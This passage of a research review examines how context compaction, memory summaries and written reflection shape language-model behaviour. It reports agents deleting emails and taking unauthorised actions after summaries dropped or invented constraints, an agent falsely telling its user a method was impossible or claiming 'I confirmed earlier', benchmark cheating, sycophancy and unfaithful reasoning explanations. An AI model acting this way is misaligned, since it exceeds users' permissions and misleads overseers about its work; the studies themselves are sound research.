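Compaction replaces a history c with a summary s, so the probability of answer y to question x changes from p(y | x, c) to p(y | x, s). A summary might reduce the leap-year conversation to "Established: 1900 was not a leap year." Because this summary omits the model's earlier, opposite answer, later answers about 1900 may become more consistent. If the model had settled on the wrong answer, the same kind of summary would present the mistake as established.

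Shortening an explanation can also remove a condition. If the summary reads "century years are not leap years", it omits the exception for years divisible by 400, and the model may then say that 2000 was not a leap year. If the summary records only that 1900 was not a leap year, a user who challenges this can reopen the question, because the reason is no longer in the context.

A short, correct record can still work much better than the full history. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks such as keeping track of stock in a warehouse. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with the exact state of the task after each turn, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. This gain is an upper reference for what a summary could achieve, since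 no model had to write the record.

With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers still agreed with each other much more than with the facts, so an accurate record of them would also have preserved many mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was the only model with complete data on this point.

### A plan that did not survive compaction

Woolford and Suzuki studied one coding session in which compaction changed what an agent did. The user, played by another model, had found that text copied from Pi's display with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces. The user asked the agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, to find the cause and fix one case with an add-on. After a long investigation, the agent decided to intercept Pi's copy function so that an ordinary mouse selection would produce clean text, but it wrote this decision only in its reasoning.

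The context was compacted before the agent had written any code for the add-on. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that there was no way to intercept the copy function. It found the method again only after the user objected.

The researchers froze the session just before compaction and continued it many times, changing only how the software shortened the history. They counted the plan as kept if the submitted code intercepted Pi's own copy function. Three separate copies of Claude Opus scored the code without being told which method the agent had used. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and tests in advance.

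| Model | What replaced the history | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nothing (full history) | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | pi-vcc, a digest made by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC, a record of the agent's own words | 24 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without its guidance | 20 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
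| GPT-6.1 Terra | Pi's default summary | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | TC without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 |

TC, short for transparent-compact-pi, keeps every user message and all the text the agent wrote outside its reasoning, word for word and in order, instead of having a model write a summary. It reduces each tool call to a brief entry and removes the tool outputs and the reasoning. It also tells the agent what is missing, advises it to distinguish earlier claims from evidence, and lets it search the complete session, including the reasoning.

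Two further experiments removed parts of TC. Without the guidance, the agent kept the plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18), although the test could have detected only a large effect. Without access to the earlier reasoning, the agent kept the plan in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the default summary and pi-vcc combined. The agent could not access the explicit decision in any of those runs, so something else must have led it to keep the plan.

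Woolford and Suzuki think much of this was due to the agent's own visible words. Just after forming the idea in its reasoning, the agent had written that it would check how the add-on interface was "wired to the TUI instance", meaning the running program that contains the copy function. TC preserved that sentence. Among the 70 runs without access to the reasoning, the agent kept the plan in 21 of the 28 where it repeated or paraphrased the sentence and in 19 of the other 42. This comparison does not prove that the sentence caused the difference, because the researchers did not test removing it on its own.

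The default summaries tended to present an open question as a negative finding. In 26 of the 35 summaries it wrote, Qwen stated without qualification that an add-on could not intercept the copy function, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this claim as their own discovery, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something that appeared only in the summary. Twelve agents doubted and checked a specific claim in the summary, but it was almost always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle.

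There was no clear link between how firmly the summary ruled out the method and whether Qwen kept the plan. GPT-6.1 Terra's results were more extreme. It described the investigation as finished in all 20 of its default summaries, concluded in 16 that no supported method existed, and abandoned the plan every time. Terra was continuing a session that Qwen had begun, so it had not made the plan itself.

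In six of the 15 runs with the full history, the agent raised the same doubts that ended the plan in many compacted runs, but it soon resolved them in favour of the original method. After compaction, the agent could easily think of the doubts again by rereading Pi's code, but the summaries had lost the reasoning that answered them.

This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that did best. They chose the session because an agent had lost its plan there, so the results do not show how often compaction has this effect. The decision appeared only in reasoning that Pi does not pass to its summariser, which made it unusually hard for the default summary to preserve. Some of the alternatives to the plan were reasonable, so abandoning it was not always a mistake. In an earlier study by the same researchers, TC's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with a stronger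 model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Within those limits, the experiment shows that perfect consistency can be misleading evidence of an agent's commitment to a plan. The model kept its plan in 15 out of 15 runs, but dropped it in most runs once a different text replaced the history. The plan did not depend on the history alone, because in about a third of the runs with the default summary, the agent returned to it, usually by rereading the code.

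### Losing the user's instructions

Instructions about how to do a task are easy to lose because the task can continue without them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call them side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the side constraint "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions.

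In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where it had not (37 per cent).

The before-and-after comparison is not quite fair because the message telling the agent to continue arrived only after compaction. A second test avoids this problem. Using the same summaries and mailboxes, the researchers repeated the constraint in the first new user message, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the constraint therefore seems to have caused much of the harm. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also redefine the task. In one session, the summary had changed a request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

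In a larger evaluation called CONPACT, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long records of chat, tool use and web research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17 per cent of the constraints on average, with the lowest rate in chat. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most overall, but its rate ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the setting.

The chat histories were artificial, which may exaggerate the loss. Each joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, with the constraint in the first user message. A summariser could have treated such an old instruction as no longer relevant, although the standard wording applied it to "the rest of this session". However, even with 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent.

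Users have some influence over which constraints a summary keeps. Most of the models that wrote summaries kept a constraint more often when it appeared late in the history, and repeating it or marking it as important also helped. Less was lost when the history was shorter, and in the records of tool use, retention reached about 90 per cent with a history of 10,000 tokens.

A separate list of constraints worked far better than any wording. The researchers had a small model read only the user's messages and copy each constraint into a list, which the software added to the summary. The list contained more than 90 per cent of the constraints in all three settings. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which followed the constraint. With the list, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per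 cent, so with the summary alone the constraints had almost no effect on the answers.

### Summarising a summary

Long tasks can require several rounds of compaction, and a constraint has to survive all of them. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. On average over five runs, 91 per cent of the decisions survived one round, 62 per cent two, and 46 per cent three.

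If each round had lost the same share as the first, about 75 per cent would have remained after three rounds (0.91³). The later rounds lost a larger share, but total compression also rose, from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold. Zahn and Chana did not test 31-fold compression in a single step, so their results do not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a shorter text.

When a decision disappeared from the summary, the model returned to the usual default without showing any uncertainty. A user who then asked the same question repeatedly might get the same confident answer each time and never learn that the project had decided otherwise.

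The model behaved differently when asked directly for lost facts. After a single summary compressed 2,000 invented drug measurements to about a thirty-seventh of their length, the model answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12, rather than inventing answers. A direct question about a missing number reveals the gap, but nothing prompts the model to look for a missing instruction.

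The exact rate of loss is uncertain. In the paper's comparison of several models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled 25 per cent of the facts at twofold compression and none at fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with 40 per cent at nearly 37-fold.

Zahn and Chana propose storing facts in a database outside the context, where the software can look them up exactly. In their tests, all the stored facts and decisions survived, as one would expect, since compaction doesn't alter the database.

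### Rules and plans that the summary adds

A summary can also add claims that the history doesn't support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for invented permissions and restrictions in summaries written by two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each synthetic task had a ledger that recorded exactly which actions the agent could take.

In a set of about 2,100 summaries, 1.2 per cent of Qwen's and 2.4 per cent of gpt-oss's contained unsupported restrictions. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1 per cent of Qwen's and 1.3 per cent of gpt-oss's. Two copies of a Claude model judged only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Their agreement with human readers on a sample of cases was limited.

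False permissions were rare but could be harmful. In one case, a manager approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only the approval. To measure the effect of such false sentences, Chu restored each session to the moment of compaction and ran it again with neutral filler in their place. Across two sets of runs, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. When the full history replaced the summary, no runs had unauthorised actions. Chu decided to pool the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

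The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing them hardly changed how often the agent asked for confirmation (126 of 148 runs before and 119 after, p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but this depended heavily on a few types of task. Many of these restrictions had followed a rejected request for the wrong file or document, so the agent may have kept asking because it still did not know the right one.

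Some restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks Chu used to develop the experiment, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with a need for approval, for example by saying it "might need approval" before publishing. The summary then presented the possibility as a requirement. The vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt may have encouraged this. When Chu replaced it with a sentence requiring approval only in cases named in the rules or the request, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0 to 1.8 per cent. On new tasks, it fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent.

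Requests for plans also encourage a model to add things that the record doesn't support. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 of them included a request for decisions or next steps. They examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with one of these prompts during simulated tasks in everyday apps. Another model judged whether each entry had a source in the tools' output or in the previous summary.

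Only 3.4 per cent of the exact identifiers, such as names and account numbers, lacked a source, compared with 21.0 per cent of decisions, 67.7 per cent of open to-do items and 86.1 per cent of pending user requests. These figures overstate how much the model invented. Min and Chen did not count the user's original request as a source, because it stayed in the context anyway, so an accurate restatement of it could count as unsupported. They also describe the judge as conservative, which makes the figures upper limits.

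In 29 of 35 traced failures, the agent caused the failure by acting on a particular entry in the summary. Tool output supported only 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and offered no support for the other 22. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend, Leslie, some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones Leslie had not asked for.

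Since a summary guides most of what an agent does next, successful runs probably followed many summary entries too. A better test of cause is to remove the unsupported entries and see whether results improve. Min and Chen did this with two models on two sets of tasks, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, but the model kept writing new ones, so removing them once would not have been enough.

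### Why benchmark scores often hold up

These losses and inventions do not always reduce an agent's performance. Salle and colleagues gave agents the long tasks of reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting and no more than about two at the highest.

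The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on the research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its score for rebuilding programs stayed roughly the same. The experiment used only three papers and two programs, with two runs for each setting, so it could have missed small effects.

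Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks suit compaction unusually well because the goal never changes, nobody interrupts with new instructions, and the agent's work stays in files it can reread. *You don't need long context* (2026) similarly distinguishes completing a long task from keeping its whole history in the context. It also gives an example where compaction must eventually fail. If an agent may need the result of any one of thousands of coin tosses, and the only record is in the conversation, a short summary cannot preserve them all.

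Rules, too, often exist only in the conversation. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all three. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers do not attribute the cheating they observed to compaction, because the cheating began before the first summary.

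Summaries of real coding sessions kept much more than CONPACT would suggest. Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent of 269 constraints given by users in 44 sessions appeared in the next summary. One likely reason is that many of these constraints described the product users wanted. Summaries omitted only 6.2 per cent of instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can therefore keep pursuing the same goal across many summaries after it has stopped following the user's limits.

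### Memory in ordinary conversation

Chat assistants also use summaries to carry information from one conversation to another. Research on this kind of memory mostly concerns what the model records about the user. The studies described here did not test whether an opinion the model expressed would survive a summary, but they show that a summary can affect a model's answers differently from the conversation it came from.

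These memories can grow in the same way as an agent's repeated summaries. *Tailored to you* (2026) prompts a model to combine its previous summary with the latest conversation and to include details about the user that are as specific as possible, which encourages the model to infer details as well as recall them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a model compared ChatGPT's stored memories with what users had written. It rated 77 per cent of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the memory recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A later conversation would include that conclusion but not the original request.

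Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared summaries of this kind with the original conversations. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done something wrong.

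The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile that a model had condensed from that conversation. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers with no history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with the full conversation and with the profile.

| Model | No history | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
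| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the longer conversation it came from. But the prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. To separate the two, an experiment would have to give the same instruction with the full conversation, or supply the profile without the instruction.

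*PersistBench* (2026) reports a similar effect of stored memories. Removing them substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, although a failure rate of about 30 per cent remained. The judge could see the memories even when the model could not, so it may have counted some chance agreement with the user's beliefs as sycophancy.

Summaries can also help a model maintain an assigned persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026) tested eight roles over 100 turns. Models that received periodic reminders drawn from memory scored 4.72 for staying in character and 4.38 for style, compared with 3.88 and 3.47 for models that had a fixed prompt and the full history. Similarly, the assistant in long coding sessions recovered quickly after one short exchange restated how it should behave. In both cases, restating the persona in the context made it steadier.

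## Whether written reflection reports what happens inside the model

A written reflection may change a model's answer, and it may accurately describe how the model reached its earlier answer, but neither guarantees the other. Researchers can test whether a reflection changes the answer by removing or replacing it and seeing what the model writes next. To test whether it is accurate, they have to compare it with the computation that produced the earlier answer.

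Suppose the model that correctly answers the leap-year question 60 times in 100 wrongly answers "yes" this time. When asked to reconsider, it writes that it forgot the rule about century years, states the rule, and changes its answer to "no". The reflection helped because the rule is now in the context. But the explanation may be false. The model usually gets this question right, so it may not have forgotten the rule, and the software may have picked the less likely token.

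Suppose a second model answers "yes" and, on review, writes that it did so because 1900 is divisible by 4. Researchers test it on other years, examine its hidden states, and confirm that divisibility by 4 determined the answer. The reflection was accurate but did not change the answer.

### How training can reward revision

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to revise without teaching it to describe its errors correctly. In the form commonly used for reasoning models, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks only the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more likely. If a solution contains a mistake, then "Wait, that's not right", then the correct answer, training reinforces the whole sequence, even if the model misidentified the mistake.

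An early method of this kind was SCoRe (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which trains models to correct their own answers. In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the reward to the reflection alone. They trained two small reasoning models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. During ordinary training, they collected wrong solutions to problems that each model solved between a third and two thirds of the time. After every five rounds, they showed the model some of these solutions, told it that they were wrong, and asked for an analysis and then a corrected solution.

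The model wrote a group of G replies to each request. Let rⱼ be 1 if the corrected solution in reply j is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reply's advantage is

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (1/G) Σₖ rₖ.

If one reply in four is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Training made the words of an analysis more likely when the advantage was positive and less likely when it was negative. It did not directly adjust the probability of the words in the corrected solution. Training therefore rewarded an analysis for leading to a right answer, whether or not it explained the original error.

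The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and DAPO are reinforcement learning methods without a reflection stage.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8 | 74.6 |
| Prompt to check the answer | 59.2 | 74.6 |
| GRPO | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| DAPO | 63.6 | 76.7 |
| ScRPO | 64.8 | 77.8 |

Training clearly helped more than prompting, but most of the improvement did not require reflection. GRPO alone accounted for 3.7 of the 6.0 points gained by the smaller model and 1.8 of the 3.2 gained by the larger one. Part of the rest came from selecting problems of medium difficulty. Without this selection, ScRPO's lead over GRPO shrank to about 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one.

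The models also became better at correcting the collected errors. The smaller model's success rate rose from 8.4 per cent to a peak of 19.0, and the larger one's from 15.2 to 31.9. But the models had been told that these solutions were wrong, so this was externally informed correction. When the researchers selected these problems, the models had solved them from scratch at least a third of the time, which is above even the peak correction rates. Starting again might therefore have worked better than analysing the wrong solution.

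### How often reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models often keep checking after finding an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the result. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. Human reviewers accepted 94 per cent of the points it identified in a sample. The researchers counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

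More than 90 per cent of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The share of corrections is low partly because the first answer was often right and needed no correction. The measure also misses revisions that a model makes before it reaches any answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that come before a sharp rise in the probability of the answer from those that come after it. In the earlier uses, the model usually extends or reconsiders its reasoning, while in the later ones it mostly double-checks a solution it has already reached. Kang and colleagues' results mainly concern this later checking.

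Examples of reflection can still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off after one to six possible answers. All six training sets had the same total length and contained only correct solutions. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on solutions with a lot of checking can therefore make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at correcting itself.

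d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a model's reasoning. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way of a car. GPT-4o judged whether each solution contained a change such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate" followed by a new approach. Only 6.3 per cent did.

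Across the three tasks combined, the smallest model's solutions were right 2.6 per cent of the time when they included a change of strategy and 16.4 per cent of the time when they did not. This comparison is misleading because the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, and those puzzles accounted for about 83 per cent of the changes. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4 per cent with a change and 32.7 per cent without. On crosswords, it was 20.1 per cent with a change and 9.6 per cent without.

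In mathematics, the difference fell from 18 points to about 8 when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem at similar settings. A model may be more likely to change strategy when its solution is already going wrong, so the remaining difference does not show that changing strategy did harm.

The researchers also prompted a change directly by letting the model answer, then asking again with the added line "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Resampling alone would have left average accuracy about the same, so something in the second request helped. But the researchers did not run a second attempt without the added line, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the instruction to reconsider. Some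 of the improvement may also have come from clearer formatting, because answers had to match the expected answer exactly to count as right.

### Where "wait" comes from, and what it signals

These changes may have been rare because of the models the researchers used. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked how often many open models wrote "wait" over the course of training. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens after training. Several of these base models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also used.

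Models usually learned the word from training text that contained it. Of 14 models that did not use it before training on other models' written reasoning, 13 used it afterward. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of training and 4.03 times after the second, which included examples of reasoning. One form of reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

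Even if a model learned to write "wait" from other text, the word can still carry information about whether there is an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Because some beginnings were correct, this test can measure false alarms, which Tsui's benchmark of planted errors cannot. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 47.1 per cent of the errors and 19.9 per cent of the correct beginnings. After it, these figures rose to 73.7 and 25.4 per cent.

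The researchers summarised how well the word separated the two cases with a standard measure,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the rate after errors, F is the rate after correct steps, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means that the word does not separate them at all. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better sign of an error even though false alarms also increased.

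Models do not need the word "Wait" to reason well. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning. The model's use of the word fell from 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens to none in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. Counting the word is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model checks its work.

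### Instability that precedes right and wrong answers

Another approach ignores the wording and looks at the probabilities behind it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, calculated an instability score for each token in a model's answer:

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ.

Dₜ measures how much the next-token probabilities differ from those one step earlier. Hₜ is the entropy of the current probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. An answer's peak instability is its highest score. On 300 school mathematics problems, the wrong answer had the higher peak in 66 to 74 per cent of all possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure varied with the model and the sampling settings.

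The timing of the peak also mattered. Among 100 answers from a small Llama model, 46 per cent of those with a peak in the first quarter of the text were right, compared with 14 per cent of those with a peak in the second half. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at peaks within a fixed early part of the text, so a lack of time to recover after a late peak doesn't fully explain it. They call instability corrective when the model settles down and answers correctly, and destructive when it remains unstable and answers wrongly.

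The late-peak result rests on only 14 answers, about two of which were right. The word "corrective" also goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not check whether the model had made and fixed an error. An early peak may mean only that there were several good ways to begin. On one model, Dₜ alone predicted errors barely better than chance, so most of the predictive power came from uncertainty. The probabilities for successive tokens differ greatly even in ordinary prose, because the kind of word likely to come next changes with each word.

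### A trained habit of revising

A trained habit of revising is the best candidate for a stable disposition because it is stored in the model's weights. A reflection prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, but a model that has learned to revise can do so in a new conversation without being asked. The habit can also respond to mistakes. OLMo-3, for example, wrote "wait" much more often after errors than after correct steps.

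A habit stored in a model's weights may still depend on the situation. Reinforcement learning raised OLMo-3's use of "wait" from 4.6 to 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on school mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, it raised the rate only from 0.03 to 0.22 when the prompt included the test's official worked examples. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 increased the trained model's rate to 76.5, and 29 per cent of its responses reached the length limit.

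To show that the habit transfers, researchers would need to train a model on one subject and test it on others, using mistakes the model had made itself and without telling it they were wrong. The test should include correct answers to show whether the model changes them unnecessarily. It should also score first and final answers separately, because an improvement in first answers can be mistaken for an improvement in revision. Researchers should compare the model with one that received the same amount of training without reflection.

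ScRPO provides the last comparison, but its training problems and benchmarks are all mathematical. Tsui's result is more encouraging because a habit of correction learned from mostly non-mathematical examples carried over to mathematics, though not to errors in users' messages.

### Whether "let me reconsider" reports anything

One view is that a phrase such as "let me reconsider" works only by changing the text that follows. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, Boggia (2026) argues that a model has "no internal module that fires on 'wait'" and no representation of changing its mind. On this view, the phrase can improve the answer by making other lines of reasoning more likely, but it doesn't report any inner event.

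Boggia is right that the phrase can redirect later text, as Tsui's experiments with an added "Wait" showed. Boggia's claim that nothing inside the model corresponds to the phrase is harder to defend, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues identified a small set of features (patterns in a model's hidden states) that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Altering many of these features changed the reasoning that followed, for instance by making the model start again, recall a fact or double-check its result.

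Something in the model's hidden states influences whether it writes "wait", and the word then influences what comes next. Neither finding shows that the explanation after the word is true. Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year and mentions that a friend who teaches history believes it was. The model answers "yes" and explains that 1900 is divisible by 4. If deleting the remark about the friend changes the answer to "no", the remark influenced the answer and the explanation left it out.

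*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) documented explanations that leave out such influences. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported similar omissions by reasoning models. *AhaPro* (2026), a test of sudden insight in picture puzzles, therefore treats written reasoning as behaviour to study, not as a faithful record of the model's computation.

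An incomplete explanation can still affect the answer. Once the model has written that 1900 is divisible by 4, that sentence is in its context and may make the model keep saying "yes" even after the user withdraws the friend's opinion.

### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which rules out a model inferring its state from its own earlier text. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, and not just turn an impulse to say a word into that word.

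A reflection about leap years can easily meet the first condition without meeting the others. A model that has read many explanations of arithmetic mistakes can guess, perhaps correctly, that it forgot the century rule. A person reading the same conversation could make the same guess.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, use a broader definition that concerns what a model will do as well as its internal state. They write π(a | s) for the probability that a model produces output a after text s. A model is introspective about some property f of its behaviour if it can accurately compute

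f(π(a | s), s)

directly, without first writing out the behaviour. For example, f might be the second word of the model's answer to a question. The researchers did not allow written reasoning, because a model could then draft the answer and read off the word.

### Whether models can predict themselves

Naphade and colleagues tested this with four tasks. In the first, a model predicted a particular word of its own future answer. In the second, it predicted which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the third, it tried to identify which of several similar prompts had produced a text it had written. In the fourth, it wrote clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the same model to guess.

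They then asked other models to make the same predictions. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). The clue task did little to distinguish between models, because nearly all scored above 90 per cent. Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another.

This is evidence that a model has some advantage in predicting itself, but the advantage may not come from observing its own states. To predict the first word of its answer, a model can begin to answer the question internally, even when it is not allowed to write out its reasoning. Its weights will tend to produce the same word, while another model has different weights and so tends to produce a different word.

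The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They compared GPT-5.2's choices after long reasoning with its immediate choices and with its predictions of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the choices after reasoning than the immediate choices were. But asking the model to predict a careful decision may itself have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully.

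Evidence from a different model, Qwen3-32B, makes this explanation plausible. The model drew on more of the dilemma's text when asked to predict its eventual choice than when asked to choose immediately. Naphade and colleagues suggest that this led to a broader analysis, like the one it would produce by reasoning in writing. If so, the model predicted its decision by doing some of the same reasoning, without needing any special knowledge of itself.

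Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model can explain its past answers. Someone can predict which of two paintings they will prefer without knowing why.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models could report a change that researchers had made to their hidden states. Asking a model to describe its natural states cannot settle the question, because no one knows independently what the right description would be. Lindsey therefore planted a known concept. For a word such as "dust", this meant recording the model's hidden state a(dust) when asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words:

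v = a(dust) − average of a(other words).

Lindsey then added a multiple of v to the hidden state h while the model answered a question:

h′ = h + αv.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report detecting something before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. If it mentioned the concept first, it might have noticed the concept only by reading its own reply.

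Claude Opus 4.1, the joint best of the models tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's public models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its success.

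The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of positive answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. In the main test, some injections may have been too weak, but the model also missed some concepts at strengths at which it detected others. In one failure, it said it detected nothing and then added that the ocean remained calm, although the injected concept was "ocean".

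Another experiment tested more directly how a model reviews its own answers. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the hidden states before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended on earlier hidden states as well as the visible text.

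This qualifies the idea that a model can identify who wrote an answer only from the speaker label. It does not mean that the model has a lasting memory of writing the answer, because the software can recompute the same hidden states from the same text. The model may in effect check whether the word fits what it would have written at that point. Such a check could help it detect planted text, but it can fail, as it did in the experiment when the model wrote that it had intended a word the researcher had inserted.

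### Noticing a change without identifying it

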